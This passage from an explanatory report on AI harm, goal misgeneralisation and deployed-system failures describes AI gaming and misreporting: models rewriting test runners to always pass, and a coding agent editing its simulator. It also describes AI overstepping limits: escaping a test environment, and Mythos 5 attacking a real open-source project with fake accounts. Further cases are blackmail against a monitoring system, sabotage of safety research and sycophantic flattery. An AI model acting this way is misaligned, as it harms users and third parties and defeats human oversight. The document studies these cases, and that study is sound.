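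When the mechanism is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of the true harm. This is cautious, but it assigns both treatments a harm of 0.2, so they tie again.

Records of patients' own choices can narrow the range. Suppose 20% of patients would die if everyone took a drug and 50% if nobody did, but only 5% die when patients choose for themselves. Then at least 15% would die if they took the drug but survive because they decline it. The share harmed is therefore between 15% and 20%. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl use a similar case to argue that counterfactual analysis is vital, because a trial alone would not reveal the danger.

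Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this with interventionist harm, their term for a treatment leading to lower expected utility than the alternative among patients with the same known characteristics. Experiments can measure this directly. The characteristics can include a patient's own preference. In the example, the drug raises the death rate among patients who would decline it, so a doctor can identify the danger without asking what would have happened to any individual. In a reply to Mueller and Pearl, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they prove that the two approaches always give the same answer about harm under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, once both use the same data.

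### The price of avoiding harm

Sarvet and Stensrud also warn that when the outcome is death, policies that give extra weight to counterfactual harm will in general let more people die. Treatment 2, for example, has a harm-penalised utility of 0.8 − 0.1λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment. If treatment 1 is unavailable and λ is above 3, the harm-averse choice is to treat nobody. In every 100 patients, the 10 whom the treatment would have killed then survive, but the 40 whom it would have saved die.

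Defenders of harm aversion can answer that not all deaths are equal, and that a doctor has a stronger duty not to kill than to save. Sarvet and Stensrud object that patients almost never find out which group they belonged to, so nobody can directly observe whether a harm-averse policy achieved its aim. This objection is strongest where harm aversion leads to more deaths. When two options have the same average outcome, as treatments 1 and 2 do, choosing the less harmful one does not worsen the average, and the remaining problem is identifying it.

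Having more than two options creates a different difficulty. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) constructs an example with three ways of managing tuberculosis and ranks the outcomes from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (a cure without side effects). Ranks 2 and 3 are drug-resistant forms of the disease, 4 is latent tuberculosis and 5 is a cure with side effects.

| Option | Outcomes | Average rank |
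|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for one sixth of patients, 4 for the rest | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest | 3.5 |

Strong antibiotics leave at most half of the patients worse off than no treatment would, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones would. A doctor who accepts any change that helps at least as many people as it harms would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of the patients worse off than no treatment would.

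The circle appears because this rule is based on how many people are worse off, not on how much worse off they are. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of each loss. With one fixed default, it gives each option a single score, so the scores cannot form a circle. But their method can also give odd results if the default changes whenever a new treatment becomes standard. All three options here have the same average, so if utility equals rank, any harm aversion above zero favours whichever option is already in use.

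Sawant and Stensrud prefer to rank treatments by expected utility, which never produces a circular ranking. The order depends on the values given to the outcomes. One reasonable-looking set of values puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and another reverses that order.

### Limiting harm from decision support

Some of these problems are easier to handle when a system advises a person whose unaided decisions are on record. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines systems that help an expert classify something, such as a medical image, by providing a shortlist of labels from which the expert must choose. Shortlists can raise average accuracy, but they can also make an expert fail who would have succeeded alone, most obviously when the right label is missing from the list.

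The method sets a limit on how often this harm may happen. It uses decisions that experts made alone to estimate what the same experts would have decided with the system, so the harm can be estimated before deployment. The estimate assumes that an expert who finds the right label on a long list would also find it on a shorter version that still includes it. Under this assumption, harm occurs only when the expert was right alone and the system leaves out the right label, and such cases can be counted in past records.

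A setting in the system determines how long the shortlists are. If k of n past cases would have involved harm, the method allows a setting only if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 999 records and a limit of 1%, a setting may have at most 9 such cases. The added 1 allows for the next, unseen case.

Nobody can verify the assumption, because it concerns what one expert would have done with two different lists. A weaker version, that experts are on average at least as likely to find the right label on the shorter list, is testable, but it gives only a range for the share of cases harmed. Suppose experts were right without the system in 770 of the 999 cases, the system would have omitted the right label in 8 of these, and the right label was on the system's list in 220 of the cases they got wrong. The share harmed is then at least 8 / 999, or 0.8%, but could be as high as 228 / 999,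 or 23%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the two bounds is often large in practice too.

The researchers tested the method on noisy photographs with 16 possible labels, using 32,431 decisions that people had made alone and 194,407 that people had made with shortlists. Under the stronger assumption, every system that shortened the list did some harm. The method usually kept the harm below the limit, but at a limit of 1% it ruled out the most accurate systems. Designers therefore had to choose between more correct answers overall and fewer cases in which the system turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

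The tests covered only one set of images, and the method treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would be hard to defend in medicine. A low average rate of harm could also hide a high rate in one group of patients. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the past records. If the distribution shifts, the system may omit the right label far more often than estimated from those records.

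## Does a more capable system with a wrong goal do more damage?

A more capable system with a wrong goal can do more damage, because it can change more of the world in pursuit of that goal. It may also just get better at something useless. Which of these happens depends mostly on whether pursuing the wrong goal uses up things people value and whether anyone stops the system in time.

### The argument from competence

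Langosco et al. and Ngo et al. both warn that a wrong goal can be more dangerous in a more capable system. Marklund et al. make the strongest version of this claim in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, arguing that catastrophe requires extraordinary competence under the conditions they consider.

Almost by definition, a system that can do everything another can, and more, can cause outcomes at least as bad. But it may have no reason to cause them. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin would still do so, and score zero, if it could jump twice as high. The claim that a more capable system with a wrong goal does more damage therefore needs a reason why wrong goals would lead towards bad states rather than irrelevant ones.

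Hadshar cites some experimental support from 2022 work by Pan and colleagues, in which more capable agents with misspecified goals diverged further from their designers' intentions than less capable agents did, sometimes very suddenly. Those agents had faulty rewards, so this was specification gaming, but capability could have a similar effect when a system learns the wrong goal from correct feedback.

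### Features left out of the goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) offers a reason why wrong goals might lead towards bad states. It describes the world as a set of features that people value, with too few resources for them all to be high at once. A robot maximises a proxy that counts only some of these features.

In their example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

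Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the two rewarded features, revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four features are at 5. It then falls back to 16 when the rewarded features reach 7 and the others fall to 1. If no feature can fall below zero, the system stops when diversity and well-being reach zero and the total is about 14.1. The proxy, which is the sum of the rewarded features, rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

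The loss is small in this case because the neglected features cannot fall any further. In a simpler, invented example where they can, engagement and well-being share a budget of 4, and an amount s of either is worth 1 − 2⁻ˢ. Negative well-being could mean that users have become hostile to one another.

| Engagement | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
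| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −14.00 |

The first two units of engagement produce a gain of 0.75 and reduce well-being by 0.19. The last two produce a gain of only 0.01 and reduce well-being by 12. The system pursues both increases in engagement because its proxy includes only the gain.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this eventually happens with any fixed proxy that leaves out at least one feature, under two conditions:

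- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. More precisely, for every level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

The total can then fall below any level, including the no-deployment baseline. This result holds however the robot optimises, as long as it keeps optimising. The model does not represent ability separately, but a more capable system would presumably move through the table faster and further. A weak one might never get past the second row, where its users would have good reason to be satisfied with it.

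### Proxies that include every feature

The result covers only proxies that completely ignore at least one feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* reports that Neth (2026) praised the work in a review but pointed out this limit, since a proxy might include every feature and still be simpler than what people want.

Weighing the features wrongly can be a milder fault. Suppose people value 2a + b, a system maximises a + 2b, and a² + b² cannot exceed 100. The best possible state is worth 22.4 to people, and the state the system reaches is worth 17.9. That state is still efficient, meaning that neither feature can rise without the other falling. But some efficient states may be terrible. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives the example of a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. One possible proxy leads it to cook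 as many meals as it can from the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely.

Another example in the paper shows more directly how damage can grow with power. Two trains approach a junction, and an agent sets a switch for each. People value the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy could match these values for the first three results but assign 1 to the crash.

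The paper's "Boltzmann optimiser" represents an agent's power by a number k. If all results are equally likely to begin with, the agent brings about each one with probability proportional to eᵏᵛ, where v is the value it gives that result. The table applies this formula to the wrong proxy and to the correct values.

| Power k | Chance of a crash with the wrong proxy | Average value to people with the wrong proxy | Average value to people with correct values |
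|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 0.90 |

The two agents' goals differ on only one result in four, and without power the agents are equally useless. As they gain power, the one with the intended goal becomes more useful, while the other becomes more dangerous.

If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass a test that tolerates disagreement about even one state. A junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, so nobody could check them all by hand. But this shows only that a catastrophic proxy is possible. To say how likely training is to produce one, researchers would need to know which proxies training favours.

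### How much designers would have to specify

Marklund and colleagues try to show that bad proxies are usual. They assume that designers fix a proxy reward before the agent learns how its environment works, and that the agent then maximises this reward with full knowledge of the environment. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network would probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world to suit that reward, perhaps beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold chosen between the values of these two cases.

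Let V be the threshold and v the average value that results from maximising an arbitrary reward, plus half a standard deviation. Let p be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about what the designers want:

(1 / p) × [V log₂(V / v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − v))]

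The bracketed term grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1 / p accounts for the chance that a good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designers have to supply alternatives. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the bracketed term is about 4 and the designers need at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

Half a gigabyte is feasible, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real amount to be prohibitive, because describing a single outcome could take terabytes and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions. These are rough guesses, and they depend on the proof's strong assumption that nobody can use the value of one outcome to infer the value of another. In contrast, someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of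 similar outcomes with the same value, but they still assume that nobody can use knowledge about one group to learn about the others. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. However little information designers can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without any information, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. As with the recommender, moderate optimisation can help where unlimited optimisation would be disastrous.

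The theory also leaves out the systems most relevant to goal misgeneralisation. Developers usually stop training and release a system whose policy no longer changes. Such a system may only repeat behaviour that worked in training, without searching for whatever scores highest on its proxy. Marklund and colleagues say that future work should establish when these frozen systems are safe. Until then, their theorem applies to a misgeneralised goal only to the extent that the system behaves like a powerful optimiser of that goal.

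### From waste to damage

Marklund and colleagues give an example of how a wrong objective could cause real damage. A coding agent maintains the software that manages a power grid, and it is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

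The agent could do this only because it had access to both the safety thresholds and the test. If it could only propose changes for engineers to review, the same goal might lead only to rejected proposals. Limited access also makes incompetence safe in this example, because a clumsy agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

Fewer shutdowns also reduce the equipment's safety margin, which the reward does not measure. Most of the wrong goals in the experiments did not harm anything outside the reward. An agent that collects useless keys loses time, but the chests are still there when it has finished.

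Losses are harder to recover from when a system takes irreversible steps. In the tree-chopping game, the forests recovered from the agent's mistake only when trees could still grow back.

Finally, the system has to continue after its proxy and the intended goal have come apart. Someone who could see the true value in the recommender example would stop at the peak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two kinds of intervention can help:

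- If the robot keeps every omitted feature constant, people can design a proxy for which every gain is a real gain. However, this is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of the features.
- People can keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the features that matter most at the moment. This works if the robot does not squander resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

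If the robot might instead sacrifice a lot of one feature for a tiny gain in another, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. Both interventions also work only if the robot does not interfere with them. When the coding agent altered its own tests, for example, it removed the warning that would have prompted someone to step in.

Greater capability makes most of these conditions easier to meet. A faster system leaves people less time to respond, and a more skilled one finds more ways to affect things its designers never thought to protect. But greater skill does not by itself give a system more access, and developers can decide how much access to allow.

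### When a wrong goal is merely useless

Hadshar found in 2023 that the known examples of goal misgeneralisation were not harmful in themselves, and that all of them came from demonstrations. She also argues that misspecified goals in general can cause large-scale harm only if they are close enough to the right goal for people to trust the system with something important, and then diverge from it extremely. Many wrong goals would not meet both conditions, because they are either obvious before deployment or too slight to do much harm.

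A distribution shift can make a goal that looked right diverge completely from the intended one, but the result may still be harmless. The mouse that ran to the corner had diverged from its intended goal as far as possible, as measured by its score, but it only stood in the wrong place.

A very capable optimiser can be just as useless. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that has to pass through an instrumental goal, useful only as a means, to reach a final goal. The final goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If this takes 100 steps, pursuing the final goal gives an average of about M / 100 per step. If a faulty proxy gives M / 20 for each step at the instrumental goal, the agent does better by staying there forever. A weak agent might occasionally wander off and reach the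 final goal, but a perfect optimiser of this proxy never does. Its ability makes it less useful, but it does no damage unless holding on to the instrumental goal deprives others of something, as it might if the goal were money or computing power.

The experiments cannot show how common such harmless failures are, because few of the games gave an agent any way to do worse than doing nothing. Only the sphere-visiting agent with a bad guide clearly did worse. Hadshar suggests that harmful forms of goal misgeneralisation may require systems that pursue goals more consistently, or reason more abstractly, than those of 2023 did. AI agents have since become far more capable, so the mild early examples are weak evidence about what current systems could do.

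### Does exploiting rewards lead to wider misconduct?

A wrong goal would be more dangerous if learning it led a system to learn other wrong goals too. Researchers have tested this by teaching language models to cheat on coding tasks and then checking whether they misbehave elsewhere. They call the wider misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". The cheating is specification gaming, because the flaw is in the reward, but any misbehaviour in other situations depends on how the model generalises.

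In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that models that learned to exploit coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about possible tricks, such as ending the program before any test could run. They then checked, among other things, whether the model would use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat.

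The effect depended on how the training described cheating. When the instructions said exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the same attitude in advance, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

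In 2026, another team trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks and found almost no wider misconduct. Both models learned to cheat reliably. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran its tests with one that always reported success. The cheating carried over to some unfamiliar tasks. But training made essentially no difference on tests for sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and similar misconduct, and nearly all scores were close to zero.

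The table compares these experiments with a further attempt to reproduce Anthropic's result using openly available models.

| Models | How they learned of the exploits | Exploits | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | Synthetic documents or hints in the instructions | In coding tasks from the company's own training | Strong and consistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Hints in the instructions | A few simple tricks | Clear increase |
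| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Synthetic documents or hints in the instructions | Three tricks | Inconsistent |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | By trial and error in training | Many, some specific to a task | Almost none |

Only the models that found the exploits for themselves showed almost no wider misconduct. Hints and documents may lead a model to represent cheating as a single trait, which it already associates with bad characters, whereas trial and error may teach it only a collection of tricks. The success of the reworded instructions fits this explanation. But when the researchers told Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS during training that cheating was evil, the models kept cheating and still did not misbehave more widely.

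The choice of model may matter as much. GPT-OSS 120b also showed little increase in misconduct in the experiment that gave it hints. But both it and Kimi K2.5 became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. The four experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and failed attempts to produce the effect may be less likely to be published.

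There is also no sign that the effect grows with ability. Among the Olmo models trained on synthetic documents, the 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of tests after one training run and 39% after another, compared with 25% and 15% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Two sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend. Cheating, however, did seem to depend on ability. In unfamiliar tasks, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS often tried one trick and then gave up, or misidentified what would earn a reward. A more capable model with the same tendency to cheat would probably find more to exploit, even if it never learned to blackmail anyone.

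## Which failures of deployed systems did net harm?

Official definitions of AI incidents cover harmful events but not what would have happened without the system, so they can't establish net harm. The evidence from five well-known cases is uneven. A breast-screening program and one robotaxi service appear to have done more good than harm. A hospital warning system performed far worse than forecast, but nobody has established whether it left patients worse off overall. A chatbot update was worse than the version it replaced. In a government test, an AI model tried to attack a real software project, but investigators found no resulting damage.

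### What regulators count

The EU AI Act calls an incident or malfunction "serious" if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025).

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. A company must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure.

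The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty as partly an early warning system. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents and malfunctions. A shortfall can therefore lead to a serious incident, but the company has to report it only if one of the four results follows.

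The reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed its main obligations for high-risk systems, the news site Forkast reports. These will now apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so companies may file few such reports before then.

Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

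The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". According to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm such as injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights or damaged property.

None of these definitions measures a net effect. Suppose self-driving cars replaced human drivers in a city and cut road deaths from 100 a year to 40. If the cars' software caused all 40, each death would be an incident, but no report would count the 60 deaths avoided. Or suppose a program for ranking patients delays treatment slightly for thousands of people, and a few more of them die than before. It may be impossible to trace any one death to the program, so there may be no report.

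### Five cases in brief

Four questions separate the kind of failure from its severity: whether the training feedback was correct, whether the system stayed competent, how it performed against the forecast, and how the outcome compared with what would have happened without the system.

| Case | Feedback right? | Competence retained? | Against the forecast | Against no system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
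| AI-supported mammography | Not known from the trial | Yes | At least as good | Better on most measures so far |
| Epic's sepsis model | Doubtful | Only partly | Far below | Unknown overall; one small trial found a benefit |
| Waymo's robotaxis | Not public | Mostly | Worse in some situations | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers |
| GPT-4o update | No | Yes | Far below | Unknown; worse than the previous version |
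| Mythos 5 in a UK test | Unknown | Yes | Much worse conduct than expected | No known harm |

### Breast screening with a no-AI comparison

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that measured its baseline directly by randomly assigning 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, a commercial program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

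| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could easily produce a difference of 11 between counts of this size. But the researchers set out to show only that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it met that standard. It also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

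The trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported or ordinary screening, so it could compare the effects on these women without establishing how the program was trained or whether it had learned to recognise tumours or something that usually accompanies them. If the program had relied on a misleading feature, such as a mark left by one clinic's equipment, any resulting loss of accuracy in Sweden would have shown up in the results.

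Screening with AI may have harmed some women by leading to treatment for cancers that would never have made them ill. The figures in the table imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 would probably have been found later, when they were harder to treat, while others might never have caused illness. AusDoc reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, which suggests that at least some of the earlier detection was useful. Researchers would need to follow the women for longer and compare how many die to settle the question.

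The average also does not show which patients did worse. A second radiologist might have noticed a cancer that the program scored as low-risk and the only reader missed. And the result comes from one program in one country's screening service, so a hospital that used different software, or replaced radiologists entirely with software, could not assume the same benefit.

### A sepsis warning that often came too late

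Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, also supplied them with a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) checked the model's scores against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%.

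At the alert level studied, the sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of hospital stays but missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

This was a large shortfall, but it does not establish net harm. Doctors and nurses would still have looked for sepsis without the model, and an unnecessary alert mostly wastes their time. The model could do harm if staff began to ignore alerts in general, or were reassured by the absence of an alert. The Michigan study compared scores with diagnoses, so it could not measure either effect.

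Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a small randomised trial of Epic's sepsis model in a Cleveland emergency department, where staff, including a pharmacist, saw the alerts for some patients and not for others. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent more of the next four weeks alive and out of hospital. A model with poor accuracy can evidently help if the hospital organises a good response to it. But the trial covered only about 600 patients in one department, so it cannot show what happened in the many hospitals that used the model differently.

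The model fell short partly because of what it learned to predict. Its training labels relied on billing codes, which are an unreliable record of who had sepsis and when it began. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how much this mattered. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. This fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, hardly better than chance, when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture.

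The model seems to have been good at recognising patients whose doctors were already worried. That resembles a proxy goal, and it would be goal misgeneralisation if the labels had been right and the model could easily have learned to recognise early sepsis, but it is unclear whether either condition held. Faulty labels and a lack of ability explain the behaviour at least as well, especially since early sepsis is hard for anyone to detect.

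Epic released a second version in 2022 that no longer used antibiotic orders and that hospitals could train on their own patients. Both changes address likely causes of the shortfall. Even a much more accurate version would need a trial like the one in Cleveland, because accuracy does not show whether patients recover sooner.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

The obvious comparison for self-driving taxis is with human drivers on the same roads. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator, compared the two using 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

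The authors work for the company, and the human figures are estimates, since people do not report every crash. But these differences are so large that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not reverse them. The data are too limited to compare death rates. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in roughly one death over the distance studied, and a count of zero or two would have been almost no evidence of a difference.

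A system that performs well on average can still fail in specific situations. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars because some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers. In December it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had passed school buses that had stopped for children. Such recalls are usually software updates, and the cars stay in service.

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because a child may be crossing. This exposed children to a risk that a law-abiding driver would not have imposed, although nobody reported an injury. Waymo does not publish enough about its training for outsiders to tell whether the software misread the buses, which would be a lack of ability, or recognised them and had learned the wrong rule for passing. Either way, judging whether the service did net harm requires weighing these incidents against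 the crashes it avoided.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the company, the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If so, a human driver would probably have hurt the child more. But the estimate comes from Waymo's own model, and it assumes the human would have approached at the same speed, when a careful driver might already have slowed down for the school.

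A robotaxi operated by Cruise did net harm in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the collision for an impact on the car's side, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She would have been less badly hurt if it had stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after most minor crashes, but the software misjudged this one, and its rule for pulling over took no account of someone under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

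Neither company's record shows whether robotaxis in general do net harm. Waymo's results apply only to its own software in the cities where it operates. They also depend on each trip replacing one by car. A passenger who would otherwise have taken a bus, which is very safe, may be no safer in a robotaxi.

### A chatbot trained to please

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and OpenAI acknowledged that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users posted conversations, some of them probably staged, in which the model praised people for stopping their medication.

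OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) attributes much of the model's sycophancy to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right. OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case is closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralisation, because the feedback itself favoured agreeable answers. It was not a loss of competence either, since the model remained fluent and capable.

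The forecast was wrong because it relied on much the same measure. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Comparing a new version with the old one on real users usually gives strong evidence, but this comparison measured what users liked rather than whether the answers served them well. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some of its own testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

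The update made GPT-4o worse than the previous version, and restoring that version was an easy fix. It is unknown whether the updated model did net harm compared with having no chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT every week, and most of their questions about recipes or spreadsheets probably got useful answers during those days. But the model also encouraged the delusions or bad decisions of an unknown number of people, and nobody measured what happened to them or what they would have done without the chatbot. Even a very small share of so many users could be thousands of people.

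### An attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after release. In July 2026 it gave several models a security exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to find out what the models could do.

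In the most serious run, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went outside the exercise, proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. A human reviewer rejected the malicious code, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity.

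#### Wrong goal or mistaken belief

Mythos 5 remained competent. It pursued the exercise persistently, changed its approach when something failed and tried to hide what it had done. However, it had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas", so it might have been pursuing an acceptable goal in the false belief that they weren't real. If so, it lacked the ability to judge its situation.

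Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access, and separately asked it about the situation.

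With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But even with all 16, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 attempts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

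The system's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence that the maintainer was a machine. In 12% of its answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the whole environment was artificial, although the year was 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, none of which supported the opposite conclusion.

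A merely confused model should make some mistakes in each direction. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so general incompetence is unlikely to explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served to complete the assigned task. They are cautious about the diagnosis because much of their evidence comes from the model's own reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

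This looks more like a wrong goal than a lack of ability, but it may not be goal misgeneralisation. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest two possible causes:

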